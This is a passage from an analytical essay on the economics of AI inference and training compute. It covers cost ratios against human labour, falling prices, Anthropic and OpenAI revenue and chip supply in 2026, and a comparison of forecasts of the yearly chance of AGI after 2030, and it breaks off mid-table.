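The main weakness of Woodruff's method is that models may succeed only on the cheaper tasks, in which case the median would leave out the expensive ones. Of two tasks that each take a person two hours, a model may solve one for $3 of computation and fail the other after $50. Woodruff checked this at the 80% time horizon, where models solve most of the tasks, and again found ratios well below 1 with no upward trend. Counting failed attempts raised the ratios for OpenAI's early reasoning models but changed them little for most others.

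These checks support the flat trend more than the exact level of 3%. Other errors could make that figure too high or too low. METR ran different models with different supporting software, and the models weren't set up to save money, so the same work might have cost less. But developers may have trained their models on similar tasks, which would make the models look cheaper than they are on unfamiliar work.

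Customers also pay for failures. A METR note on measures of ability (2026) describes the "cost of pass", which Erol and colleagues introduced in 2025. It is the cost of one attempt divided by the chance of success. At the 50% time horizon, a customer needs two attempts on average. If failures cost as much as successes, a cost ratio of 3% per attempt becomes 6% per success.

Human time can cost more than the inference. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest effort setting, cost $1.24 per task in inference on a set of programming tasks that it always solved. Adding about six minutes of the user's waiting time, valued at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour, raised the cost to $4.62. Users can often do something else while they wait, but they still have to check the work. If checking each attempt takes a tenth of the time the task would take a person,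 checking two attempts adds 20% of the human cost, more than three times as much as the inference.

On longer tasks, the price depends heavily on how much quality the customer wants. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared models on demanding AI research and engineering tasks in mid-2026. Claude Opus 4.7 achieved the best score, 0.790, at an average cost of $89.90 per attempt. GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 at $16.50, so scoring 0.018 points higher cost more than five times as much per attempt. Even $89.90 would buy only about 45 minutes of an engineer's time at Ord's rate.

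For some work there is no meaningful cost ratio yet, because an inexpensive AI attempt saves no money if a person must redo the job. In November, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch would expect of an employee on tasks from Epoch's own work.

### Falling prices for the same capability

An ability that is too expensive at first may soon become affordable. In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI estimated very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. On FrontierMath, a difficult maths test, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of the problems in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, or about fivefold a year.

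The cost per task falls because developers train smaller models to imitate larger ones, teach models to reason more concisely and serve each token with less computation, and because chips improve. Epoch AI thinks the decline might slow, because a model may need some minimum size to work well as a general agent. Small models that imitate larger ones also tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses, so the measured decline may be faster than the real one.

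Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, separated the contributions of hardware, competition and algorithms. They combined test scores and token counts with historical prices from April 2024 to November 2025, then estimated how quickly the price fell for a given score. Anyone can run open-weight models, so their suppliers have little room for high profit margins. The researchers therefore treated the faster fall among other models as an effect of competition. They divided out the improvement in chips and attributed the remainder to algorithms. Their estimates for the most cost-effective models imply:

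| Yearly fall in price | Science questions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Hardware | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Algorithms | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| Total | 5.3× | 11.7× |

The three factors multiply to give the total. Competition gives a one-off gain, because profit margins can fall only so far. Hardware could keep improving at 1.4 times a year, the same rate Nesov expects after the slowdown. Algorithms contribute most, but they might improve more slowly once growth in compute for experiments slows.

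Newer estimates show costs falling faster. Epoch AI's *The plunging price of thought* (2026) found that the cost of a given performance had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, across five tests of mathematics, science and games. Prices can fall even faster when models have only just learned to do something. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026) reports that the lowest average inference cost for one step of a robot's task fell from $2.36 to $0.38 in 55 days. For the longer run, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the cost of a fixed AI workload would fall at least fourfold a year even if investment stopped growing, assuming that algorithms keep improving threefold a year.

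The best models have nevertheless become more expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of achieving a record score rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The questions in these tests don't get longer, so this increase brings AI costs closer to human costs. When the researchers held price constant, the estimated rate of progress fell by 48% on science questions, but by only 19% on software tasks and 15% on competition mathematics. The software estimate rests on just 13 data points, but it fits Woodruff's finding that higher spending relative to human cost explains little of the progress on METR's tasks, which are also mostly software.

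### A thirtyfold reserve

If AI costs 3% as much as a person, customers could buy about 30 times as much inference per task before AI cost as much as human labour. Woodruff's flat trend suggests that developers had not been using up this gap, so most of it may remain when pretraining budgets level off.

Under the earlier rule of thumb, 1,000 times the inference matches 100 times the training compute, so a 30-fold increase in inference matches about ten times the training compute. Developers would need about four times as much inference per task each year to make up for slower growth in training compute, so the 30-fold reserve would last about two and a half years.

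This is a one-off gain. The earlier formula for the yearly chance of AGI gives each further order of magnitude of effective compute about a 10% chance of being enough for AGI. Using the whole reserve would add roughly one such 10% chance, whether developers used it in one year or over ten. Afterwards, the yearly chance would return to the level set by other sources of progress.

Customers would get less from the reserve if they used it only for repeated attempts. Suppose that every extra hour of a task adds the same risk of failure, that each attempt costs 3% of the human price, and that a free and perfect checker recognises success. The expected cost then rises exponentially with the length of the task:

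| Task length | Chance of success | Average number of attempts | Cost compared with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × time horizon | 50% | 2 | 6% |
| 2 × time horizon | 25% | 4 | 12% |
| 3 × time horizon | 12.5% | 8 | 24% |
| 5 × time horizon | 3.1% | 32 | 96% |
| 7 × time horizon | 0.8% | 128 | 384% |

Repeated attempts would make tasks up to about five times as long as the time horizon affordable. At the doubling times Woodruff measured, better models lengthened the horizon by the same factor in about seven months. Even a tenfold fall in cost would lengthen the longest affordable task by only another 3.3 time horizons.

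More spending on agents sometimes hardly helps. METR (2026) measured an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person becomes better value than an agent. The task was to speed up a small language model's training, which volunteers had already improved many times. A further 1% improvement took a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500. Agents spent around $10,000, mostly on experiments, but their expenditure horizons were only between zero and about $3,000.

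The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 achieved the best result, an improvement of about 1.5%. GPT-5 made no real progress. METR suggests that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement and then run out, so running an agent twice doesn't double the gain. Cheaper inference would not remove this limit. METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, which are newer and might do better.

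### Growth after the reserve

Once AI costs as much as a person, inference per task can keep growing only if computation gets cheaper or the work is worth more than human wages. With constant spending per task, the same rule of thumb shows how much of the lost growth in training compute cheaper inference could replace:

| Source of cheaper inference | Growth in inference per task | Share of lost growth replaced |
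|---|---|---|
| Better chips only | 1.4× a year | about a quarter |
| Better chips, and algorithms that slow with compute | 1.9× a year | a little under half |
| Better chips, and algorithms that keep improving 3× a year | 4.2× a year | all of it |

The last two rows are too optimistic because they partly count the same discoveries twice. A developer can use a better training method to get the same ability from a smaller model, which makes inference cheaper, or to get more ability from a model of the same size. It cannot get the full benefit of both, and effective compute already includes the gain in ability. Methods that make the same model cheaper to run are not counted twice. The rule of thumb may also fail after a few years of such growth, since each way of using more inference works only over a limited range. Better chips are therefore the most dependable source of lasting growth, but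 they offset only a modest share of the loss from slower training growth.

Some work is worth far more than the wages of the person who would do it, such as when an AI system can finish in a day what would take a team months, or solve a problem that no person has solved. AI research seems like one such case. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, had recently been doubling about every month. The heaviest users' agents cost up to $23,000 a day, enough to pay about 24 engineers at $120 an hour. Much of the growth in use, though, may come from running more agents at once rather than using more inference on each task.

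A system could count as AGI even if it cost more than human labour, because AGI is defined by what AI can do. A developer could run such a system at a loss to show that it works, or use it only for the developer's most valuable research. If the system first cost 100 times as much as human labour, it would match the cost of human labour in less than two years if its cost fell 13-fold a year, Epoch AI's figure for the recent rate of decline. It would take a little over three years if the cost fell fourfold a year, and almost 14 years if only better chips reduced it.

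## Revenue, spending and chip supply

Inference spending can keep growing after pretraining budgets level off, but probably for only a few years at close to its present pace. Revenue also pays for research and training, so strong sales would delay the levelling off of training budgets. Training and inference depend on the same supply of chips. Much of the growth in inference may go to serving more customers, which does not make models more capable.

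### Revenue in 2026

Anthropic published detailed accounts in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. Drawing on them, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025. It then took in more in each of the first three quarters of 2026 than in all of 2025. OpenAI had more revenue in 2025, at $13.07 billion, but Anthropic overtook it in the second quarter of 2026.

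| | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Anthropic, adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |
| OpenAI, revenue | $6.7 billion | $10 billion |
| OpenAI, adjusted operating margin | −150% | −109% |

The adjusted operating margin is operating profit as a share of revenue, leaving out stock-based pay and some unusual charges. OpenAI's margin of −109% means that, without those items, it spent $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, notes that Anthropic counts all sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. This difference may account for part of Anthropic's lead.

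Both companies show signs of slowing. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. It added $6.9 billion of quarterly revenue in the second quarter but only $5.4 billion in the third, so the larger base doesn't fully explain the slowdown. OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year at the end of September. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), they were still at that level two months later, and the company's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections.

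Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, considers whether Anthropic's revenue is still growing exponentially despite a slower quarter, or whether demand for its coding tools and other products is close to saturation. One quarter is too little data to tell which is right. Growth of 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue by 4.7 in a year, about twice the 2.35-fold yearly rise that Nesov calculated for the cost of the largest training systems.

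### What a dollar of revenue buys

Anthropic's inference spending has grown much more slowly than its revenue. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that the company spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, 135% more than a year earlier. Revenue rose 14-fold over the same period, to $16.3 billion.

Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, was therefore about 85%, the figure given in Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. The same numbers imply a margin of only about 12% a year earlier, so Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on inference had grown about sixfold.

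Most of Anthropic's compute went to research. Kahn gives $9.7 billion for research computing in addition to inference, but this is more likely to be the total including inference. If the two were separate, compute would have cost $12.1 billion over the half-year. Anthropic's entire compute bill for the second quarter was $5.6 billion, which would leave $6.5 billion for the first quarter, more than that quarter's revenue. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that compute cost less than revenue in the first quarter. The 2025 figures below are calculated from Parekh's ratios of compute cost to revenue.

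| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.2 billion | $16.3 billion |
| All compute | about $2.3 billion | $9.7 billion |
| Serving customers | about $1.0 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Research and training | about $1.3 billion | about $7.3 billion |
| Share spent on serving | about 44% | about 25% |

If Kahn's reading is right after all, the serving share in 2026 was 20%. Either way, the split is approximate, because the cost of serving customers may include more than compute, and a company has some freedom in how it assigns shared chips. But the shift toward research is clear, since spending on research compute grew between five and six times, more than twice as much as spending on inference.

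So far, Anthropic's sales have supported research more than inference. This strengthens the argument that customers can pay for the next round of training, but weakens the simplest argument against a slowdown, which is that customers pay for ever more inference and inference makes the models better.

OpenAI still relies on investors for much of this money. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's costs for 2025 at $34 billion, or $2.60 for each dollar of revenue. Close to half of that went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. OpenAI's losses have shrunk relative to its sales, but its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10.9 billion in the third.

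A developer can also use a high margin to cut prices, but the money it gives up can't fund research. If Anthropic cut its prices to the cost of serving, its customers could buy almost seven times as much inference for the same money, but nothing would be left for research. Smaller cuts also have a large effect. If a developer earns $100 at an 85% margin and halves its prices while usage stays the same, revenue falls to $50, the cost of serving stays at $15, and the money left for everything else falls from $85 to $35.

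Competition is already pushing prices down. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. OpenAI's recovery in the same quarter came partly from what Dina describes as aggressive price cuts. Lower prices should increase usage, so the developers may recover some of the lost revenue.

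### Revenue as funding for training

A simple formula separates the lasting part of this effect from the one-off part:

research compute budget = revenue × gross margin × share of gross profit spent on research compute

Anthropic's research budget in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion × 0.85 × 0.53, or about $7.3 billion. The margin and the share cannot exceed 100% for long, so raising either one gives the budget a one-time increase. Once both are stable, the research budget grows at the same rate as revenue.

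Research in turn improves the models, which brings in more revenue. The cycle keeps its pace only if doubling the research budget at least doubles revenue, and Ord doubts that it will. Anthropic has recently done better than he would expect, with revenue growing 14-fold while research compute grew five- to sixfold. But most of that revenue came from businesses adopting AI coding and office tools for the first time, which each business can do only once.

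Nesov estimates that a company earning about $100 billion a year could support a training system drawing 2–5 gigawatts of electricity, and one earning $1 trillion could support 30–50 gigawatts. (A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt.) He considers annual revenue of $100 billion likely before 2030 and $1 trillion plausible by 2030–2032, but he thinks suppliers would need until about the mid-2030s to build a single 30–50 gigawatt system.

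In both estimates, the company would spend about a year's revenue on one system, which it could then use for several years. Nesov's earlier trend matched the $140 billion system of 2028 with about 5 gigawatts, or $28 billion per gigawatt. At that price, 2–5 gigawatts would cost $56–140 billion and 30–50 gigawatts would cost $840 billion to $1.4 trillion.

Anthropic is close to the first milestone. Its third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year, and one more quarter of 47% growth would bring that to $100 billion. OpenAI was halfway to $100 billion at the end of November. Anthropic would reach the trillion-dollar milestone in a little over three years if its revenue grew 2.35-fold each year, and in six to seven years if it grew 1.5-fold each year.

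Suppose revenue reaches a trillion dollars and the largest training system costs $1.4 trillion in 2035, ten times as much as in 2028. Spending then grows about 1.39 times a year. With chips improving 1.4 times a year, training compute grows 1.95 times a year.

| | Training compute per year | Yearly chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 3.55× | 10% |
| 2028–2035, budget fixed at $140 billion | 1.4× | 2.7% |
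| 2028–2035, budget rising to $1.4 trillion | 1.95× | about 5% |
| After 2035, budget fixed in either case | 1.4× | 2.7% |

The last column uses the earlier formula for the yearly chance, with algorithmic progress slowing in proportion to compute growth. Revenue on this scale would roughly double the yearly chance for seven years. The chance would still eventually fall to the same level, because growth in training compute again depends on better chips once the budget stops rising.

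This effect is separate from replacing pretraining, because the extra revenue pays for larger pretraining runs, which still face the shortage of text.

Better hardware has already postponed one part of the slowdown. Nesov had worried that no company seemed to be planning the 5-gigawatt system that his trend required for 2028–2029. He then noticed that Nvidia was designing its coming chips mainly for less precise arithmetic, which needs less hardware per operation. He now expects two to four times as much computation per gigawatt as before, so a 2-gigawatt system would keep up with the trend. A developer can switch to this arithmetic only once, and reducing precision further may harm training.

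### Paying in advance

Developers have to order the chips for inference years before customers use them. Inference spending therefore depends on forecasts and investors' confidence, much as training spending does.

Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within a year, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Tully calculates that at least $441 billion of such commitments cannot be cancelled. Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many can cut back or leave with little notice.

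Paying the remaining $825 billion evenly over five years would cost Anthropic about $165 billion a year. In the second quarter of 2026, it spent 48 cents on compute for every dollar of revenue. To keep that ratio, it would need revenue of about $345 billion a year, five times its third-quarter level. Revenue would reach that level in four years if it grew 1.5 times a year. Williams similarly concludes that annual revenue has to grow to hundreds of billions of dollars.

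At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice what it must pay in the next year, so it does not face an immediate shortage of money. The greater danger is that sales could disappoint around 2028 or 2029. The company would at first have spare chips that it could use for research, but it would have less money for its next chip order.

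Anthropic's suppliers would also suffer, because they own most of the data centres. Anthropic's capital spending in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million. The cloud companies can afford large projects. In 2025 Nesov estimated that a leading cloud company's capital spending was about $80 billion a year, three to four times the inflation-adjusted cost of the largest telecommunications projects of the dot-com boom. But that increase took 25 years, an average of about 5% a year.

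Nesov used this history to estimate how fast budgets might grow after 2030, but he did not expect smooth growth. He thought that if AI had not become a transformative commercial success by then, many AI and cloud companies would go bankrupt or become irrelevant in the early 2030s. Spending would fall and then grow faster from the lower level. The forecast that budgets will level off may therefore be too optimistic about both training and inference spending in the first few years after a disappointment.

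### Outgrowing the economy

Even without a crash, revenue cannot forever grow much faster than the world economy, assumed here to grow by 5% a year including inflation. OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $108 billion. That is about 0.09% of world output, if output is $120 trillion a year.

| Growth in their revenue | Share of the economy reaches 1% | Share reaches 10% |
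|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | late 2028 | early 2031 |
| 2.35× a year | mid-2029 | mid-2032 |
| 1.5× a year | 2033 | late 2039 |

Ten percent would be an extraordinary share for two companies, roughly a fifth of what everyone in the world earns from work. They might reach it if AI replaced much of the world's labour, but at the faster growth rates they would need to reach it within about six years. AI could also make the economy grow much faster, though an AI that did this would probably be close to AGI already.

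Once the share stops rising, revenue grows by only 5% a year. If chips improve by a factor of 1.4 each year, a constant share of revenue would buy 1.47 times as much compute each year (1.05 × 1.4). This is close to the growth rates that Nesov and his readers predicted for training after the slowdown. Inference spending reaches the same kind of limit as training spending, but at a later date.

Very fast growth in spending would support large increases in compute but reach the limit within a few years. Spending growth of 1.5 times a year could continue through most of the 2030s, but even with better chips, compute would grow only about 2.1 times a year, well below the current growth rate of training compute.

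### Chips, factories and power

More money buys more compute only if somebody can make the chips. In a comment on *Slowdown After 2028*, the reader who checked Nesov's forecast from the supply side broke the growth of training compute into three factors:

| Source of growth | Next few years | After the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips | 1.35× a year | 1.2× a year |
| More chips made for AI | 1.65× a year | 1.3× a year |
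| Larger share of those chips in one training run | 1.5× a year | none |
| Training compute | 3.3× a year | 1.56× a year |

The third factor does not affect the world's total compute. By this estimate, total AI compute grows by a factor of 2.2 a year at first and 1.56 a year afterwards. On a logarithmic scale, its growth falls by about 45%, while the growth of training compute falls by 63%. Nesov thought the supply-side method was more informative about worldwide inference than about one company's training budget. The estimate gives some support to the view that inference growth will slow less than training growth, though it would still slow a great deal.

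The supply of AI chips has been growing quickly partly because AI started with a small share of the most advanced chip production. The same reader put that share at 5–10% of the leading production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips. AI companies could use up spare capacity as fast as suppliers could provide memory and packaging (the assembly of chips into finished processors). Once they have used it all, further growth has to wait for new factories.

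If total AI compute roughly triples each year, the rate Wiblin gave for 2026, and chips improve 1.35-fold a year, the number of AI chips has to grow about 2.2-fold a year. If factory capacity grows 1.3-fold a year, AI's share of advanced chip production has to rise 1.7-fold a year, which would take it from 5–10% in mid-2025 to 100% between late 2029 and early 2031. Phones and other computers also need some of this production, so AI should reach the limit earlier. Another reader expected factory capacity to become a problem around 2028, even if investors were still willing to pay.

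The date is uncertain. If AI chip production grew by a factor of only 1.65 a year, as the first reader assumed, the spare capacity would last more than twice as long, but total compute would grow more slowly in the meantime.

The price Anthropic pays for compute already shows signs of a shortage. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, links the company's return to an operating loss to compute it bought at short notice. Nolan reports that this capacity costs significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts. When supply is tight, a richer developer can outbid others for compute, but across the industry some of the extra spending only raises prices, so growth in spending overstates growth in computing.

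Electricity imposes a similar limit. A training system of 30–50 gigawatts would need the output of 30–50 large reactors, and the developer would need more power to serve the customers who paid for the system. Developers can move chips and power between training and inference, for example by training when fewer customers are active, but they cannot use the same chip for both at once.

This competition limits how long inference can outgrow the total supply of compute. Suppose inference for customers takes 25% of a developer's compute, as at Anthropic, and the developer's total compute grows 1.56 times a year. If inference doubled every year, it would use all of the developer's compute in less than six years, leaving nothing for research or training. The developer would have to slow the growth of inference long before then, or accept slower progress in its models.

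### More users or more compute per task

Recent growth in total inference compute seems to have come mainly from more customers and more tasks. Tully reports that the number of businesses spending more than $100,000 a year with Anthropic rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900, while quarterly revenue rose about eightfold between the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Average spending per large customer therefore doesn't seem to have risen much. The count is imperfect evidence because it includes existing customers whose spending grew past $100,000.

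Woodruff's flat cost ratios point the same way, since they suggest that customers hardly buy more computation for the same work.

After the slowdown, every increase in the number of tasks would leave less for each one. If compute for serving customers grew 1.56 times a year, it would grow about 85-fold in ten years:

| Growth in number of tasks | Number of tasks after ten years | Compute per task after ten years | Equivalent increase in training compute |
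|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 85× | 19× |
| 1.2× a year | 6.2× | 14× | 5.8× |
| 1.4× a year | 29× | 3× | 2.1× |
| 1.56× a year | 85× | 1× | none |

The last column uses the earlier rule of thumb that 1,000 times the inference matches 100 times the training compute. The table includes only growth in chips. Algorithms that reduce the compute needed for each task would allow more tasks, longer reasoning or both.

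Developers have strong reasons to spend compute on more tasks rather than on better results for hard ones. If the price per unit of compute is the same, a new customer with an easy task brings in as much revenue per unit as an existing customer who wants a small improvement on a hard task, and the new customer may be easier to find.

Even in the first row, the gain is far too small to replace the lost growth in training. After ten years, training compute growing by a factor of 3.55 a year would be about 3,700 times as large as training compute growing by a factor of 1.56 a year. Spending all the new inference capacity on harder thinking instead of new users would be worth a 19-fold increase.

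## Forecasts of the yearly chance of AGI after 2030

Forecasters disagree about whether the yearly chance of AGI will fall around 2030. Some expect it to fall by half or more during the 2030s, while others implicitly expect it to rise first. Hardly any forecasters count the inference that customers pay for. The earlier formula gives a yearly chance of about 6% after the slowdown, and adding RL and inference raises this to 9% for a few years, or to 7% for longer.

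Most forecasters don't publish yearly chances. They give the dates by which they think AGI has, say, a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having arrived. Any two such dates imply an average yearly chance:

yearly chance = 1 − (S₂ ÷ S₁)^(1 ÷ n)

The implied yearly chance of AGI between two dates is 1 − (S₂ ÷ S₁)^(1/n), where S₁ is the chance that AGI has not arrived by the first date, S₂ is the same chance for the second date, and n is the number of years between them. For example, a forecast of a 10% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2033 implies a yearly chance of 1 − (0.5 ÷ 0.9)^(1/5), or 11%.

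### Nesov's two forecasts

Nesov gave percentages in a comment in July 2025, shortly after the release of Grok 4. The last column applies the formula above.

| Period | Growth in training compute | Chance that AGI arrives in the period | Implied yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2027 | 10× | 10% | 4% |
| 2028 to about 2030 | 10× | 20% | 8–12% |
| About 2030 to 2045 | 1,000× | 50% | 8% |
| After 2045, or never | – | 20% | – |

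In Nesov's forecast, the yearly chance of AGI, if it has not already arrived, hardly falls after 2030, even though compute growth slows to about 1.6 times a year. He gives later tenfold increases in compute a better chance of being enough for AGI, with 10% for the first, 22% for the second, and about 34% for each of the next three if the earlier ones were not enough. Slower growth leaves more time at each level of compute for engineering work and new ideas. The total probability he assigns to an average year drops sharply, from 7–10 percentage points to about 3, but much of that drop occurs because AGI may already have arrived.

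He made another forecast around the beginning of 2026, giving AGI a 10% chance in 2026–2027 and then about 10% a year until 2032. He expected a notably lower yearly chance in 2032–2038 and a lower one still after that, but put no numbers on either. His median was 2032–2033, which is consistent with these figures, since 10% followed by five years at 10% compounds to 47% by the end of 2032.

In this forecast, the compute available to a single developer grows two- to fourfold a year until 2029, more slowly until 2035, and even more slowly after that. The yearly chance of AGI stays high for about three years after compute growth slows because developers are still making the easier discoveries that their latest systems allow.

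In the meantime, RL had brought a relatively small model to gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and language models had begun to solve open technical problems. Nesov concluded from these results that RL could probably teach the deep skills that AGI needs, although the models' abilities remained uneven. He also thought AI companies were more likely to reach revenues of $100 billion before 2030.

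Yet he said his timeline had not notably changed, and his median moved only from about 2034 to 2032–2033. Most of his probability rests on unknown breakthroughs and on abilities that appear unexpectedly at larger scale, and he thinks both depend on compute. RL's success made it clearer to him how AGI could arrive in 2026 or 2027, by automating routine AI research, but he did not think it made arrival then more likely. Higher revenue comes too late to prevent the slowdown and would only lengthen the period of slower growth. Inference matters in his forecast only as a source of that revenue.

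### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates its own development. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers a less demanding milestone than AGI, an "Automated Coder" that could replace an AI developer's entire programming staff. It also covers a more demanding one, a "top-human-expert-dominating" AI that would be at least as good as the best experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

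The forecasters extrapolate METR's time horizons to the level they think an Automated Coder needs. They slow the trend to account for slower growth in compute and staff, and speed it up to account for AI's contribution to research. Eli Lifland then adjusted the result using his own judgement. In December 2025 he gave an Automated Coder a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. These dates imply an average yearly chance of 11% between mid-2027 and mid-2032, and 3% from then until 2085.

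The 3% is an average over more than 50 years, so the chance in 2033 could be much higher. In reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said that later dates are spread over more years partly because it projects that compute and staff will grow more slowly over time.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who also works on the model, gave AGI a 9% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of not arriving by 2050. This implies an average chance of about 11% a year after 2026. He thought progress had recently sped up because developers were rapidly scaling up RL, and that this would become harder once RL took up most of training compute. He therefore expected progress to return towards its long-run rate around then.

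The group instead shortened its timelines three months later. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one. The listed reasons all concerned recent models and how to measure them, not compute after 2030.

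In another update that summer, the AI Futures Project added two methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one on revenue. Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster, got a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80% to allow for errors in the model. His adjusted figures imply a yearly chance of about 23% before 2030 and 13% in the five years after. The forecast still used compute projections from December 2025, and Halstead had since become more optimistic about AI investment, so newer projections might lead to a smaller fall in the yearly chance.

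The model includes inference for running AI coders, which gets a fixed share of a developer's compute, as do training and experiments. It doesn't directly include inference for customers, and the revenue method ignores changes in the share of compute that serves them. An Automated Coder must do its work with no more than 5% of the developer's compute. A system that could do the same work only by using far more compute for reasoning would not count until it needed less. The forecast date for an Automated Coder is therefore less sensitive to extra inference than the date of AGI, which has no such limit in its definition.

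### How steeply compute slows

Kwa simplified the AI Futures Model from 33 parameters to eight in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). In his projection, which roughly matches the original model's, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and twofold in 2030. Yearly growth then declines gradually to 1.25-fold in 2058.

This is a much gentler slowdown than Nesov's. Compute still grows 1.7 times a year in 2040, and its growth doesn't slow to 1.4 times a year until about 2052. If the yearly chance of AGI is 10% while compute grows 2.6 times a year, and algorithmic progress slows in proportion, then by the earlier formula the chance would be 7.3% in 2030 and 5.7% in 2040, compared with 2.7% after Nesov's slowdown. Forecasters can therefore disagree about the 2030s simply because they expect different numbers of chips.

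With Kwa's parameters, AI automates 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. He assumes that human labour limits progress on tasks AI cannot yet do, and that there are always enough AI workers for the rest. Inference therefore contributes research labour in his model, but a shortage of inference can't slow research.

Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless people deliberately slow AI down or progress "hits a wall". By a wall he means that compute and staff grow more slowly from about 2030, nobody finds a better architecture, and developers find nothing new worth spending resources on. Developers have already scaled up pretraining, RL and inference, and he thinks one or two more such discoveries could keep progress going. On this view, the gains from RL and inference need not last, because a series of one-off gains could soften the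 slowdown if a new one arrived whenever the previous one ran out. Kwa does not estimate how often that would happen.

### Forecasts with no fall in 2030

Toby Ord expects the yearly chance to be highest in the 2030s. His *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) forecasts "transformative AI", which could take over the world if its goals were wrong and would double the pace of science and technology. Ord gives it about a 20% chance of arriving within five years and an 80% chance of arriving between 3 and 100 years after publication, with a median of 2038. These figures imply a yearly chance of about 4% until 2031, 6–7% from 2031 to 2038, and a little under 2% afterwards. Wiblin reported in August that Ord's median was still 2038.

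Ord's main argument is that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to justify a narrow range of dates. He did not calculate his figures from compute or count inference separately. His forecast is compatible with his expectation that compute will contribute less to progress, but its shape doesn't depend on a slowdown in any particular year.

In a September 2025 episode of Epoch AI's podcast *Epoch After Hours* about AI up to 2040, Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman expected the largest training run in 2030 to use about 10²⁹ operations, a thousand times as many as the largest run when they spoke. Sevilla guessed that runs might grow another hundredfold by 2034 as construction slowed. Growth would then still be 3.2 times a year, far above Nesov's rates.

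Sevilla and Edelman both expected AI to do all cognitive tasks as cheaply as people by about the mid-2030s. Sevilla's most likely date was 2034. Edelman usually gives 2035, with a 90% range from 2027 to 2045 or 2050. If 2035 is her median, the yearly chance is about 8% before 2035 and 14–21% afterward. She offered the range casually, and it probably understates how long AI might take. But it shows that someone can expect compute growth to slow without implicitly expecting the yearly chance to fall.

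In the discussion, Epoch AI's researchers thought that after 2030 progress might slow radically, or automation might speed up the economy and pay for more AI. They thought algorithmic progress would probably slow along with compute. Inference could still supply a hundred or a thousand times as much research labour once AI could do the work, though Edelman said this might be a one-time increase.

Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE* (2025), explicitly divides compute between training and inference, unlike the growth model of Whitfill and colleagues. According to the AI Futures Project, *GATE* predicts AGI in 2034 with its median settings. Edelman disagrees with *GATE* mainly about investment. Investors in the model weigh possible future profits, but she expects actual investors to spend some multiple of current AI revenue. If she is right, inference sales will strongly affect how much compute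 developers can build.

### Comparing the yearly chances

The table brings together the yearly chances that these forecasts state or imply.

| Forecast | Milestone | Earlier yearly chance | Later yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov, July 2025 | AGI | 8–12% (2028 to about 2030) | 8% (to 2045) |
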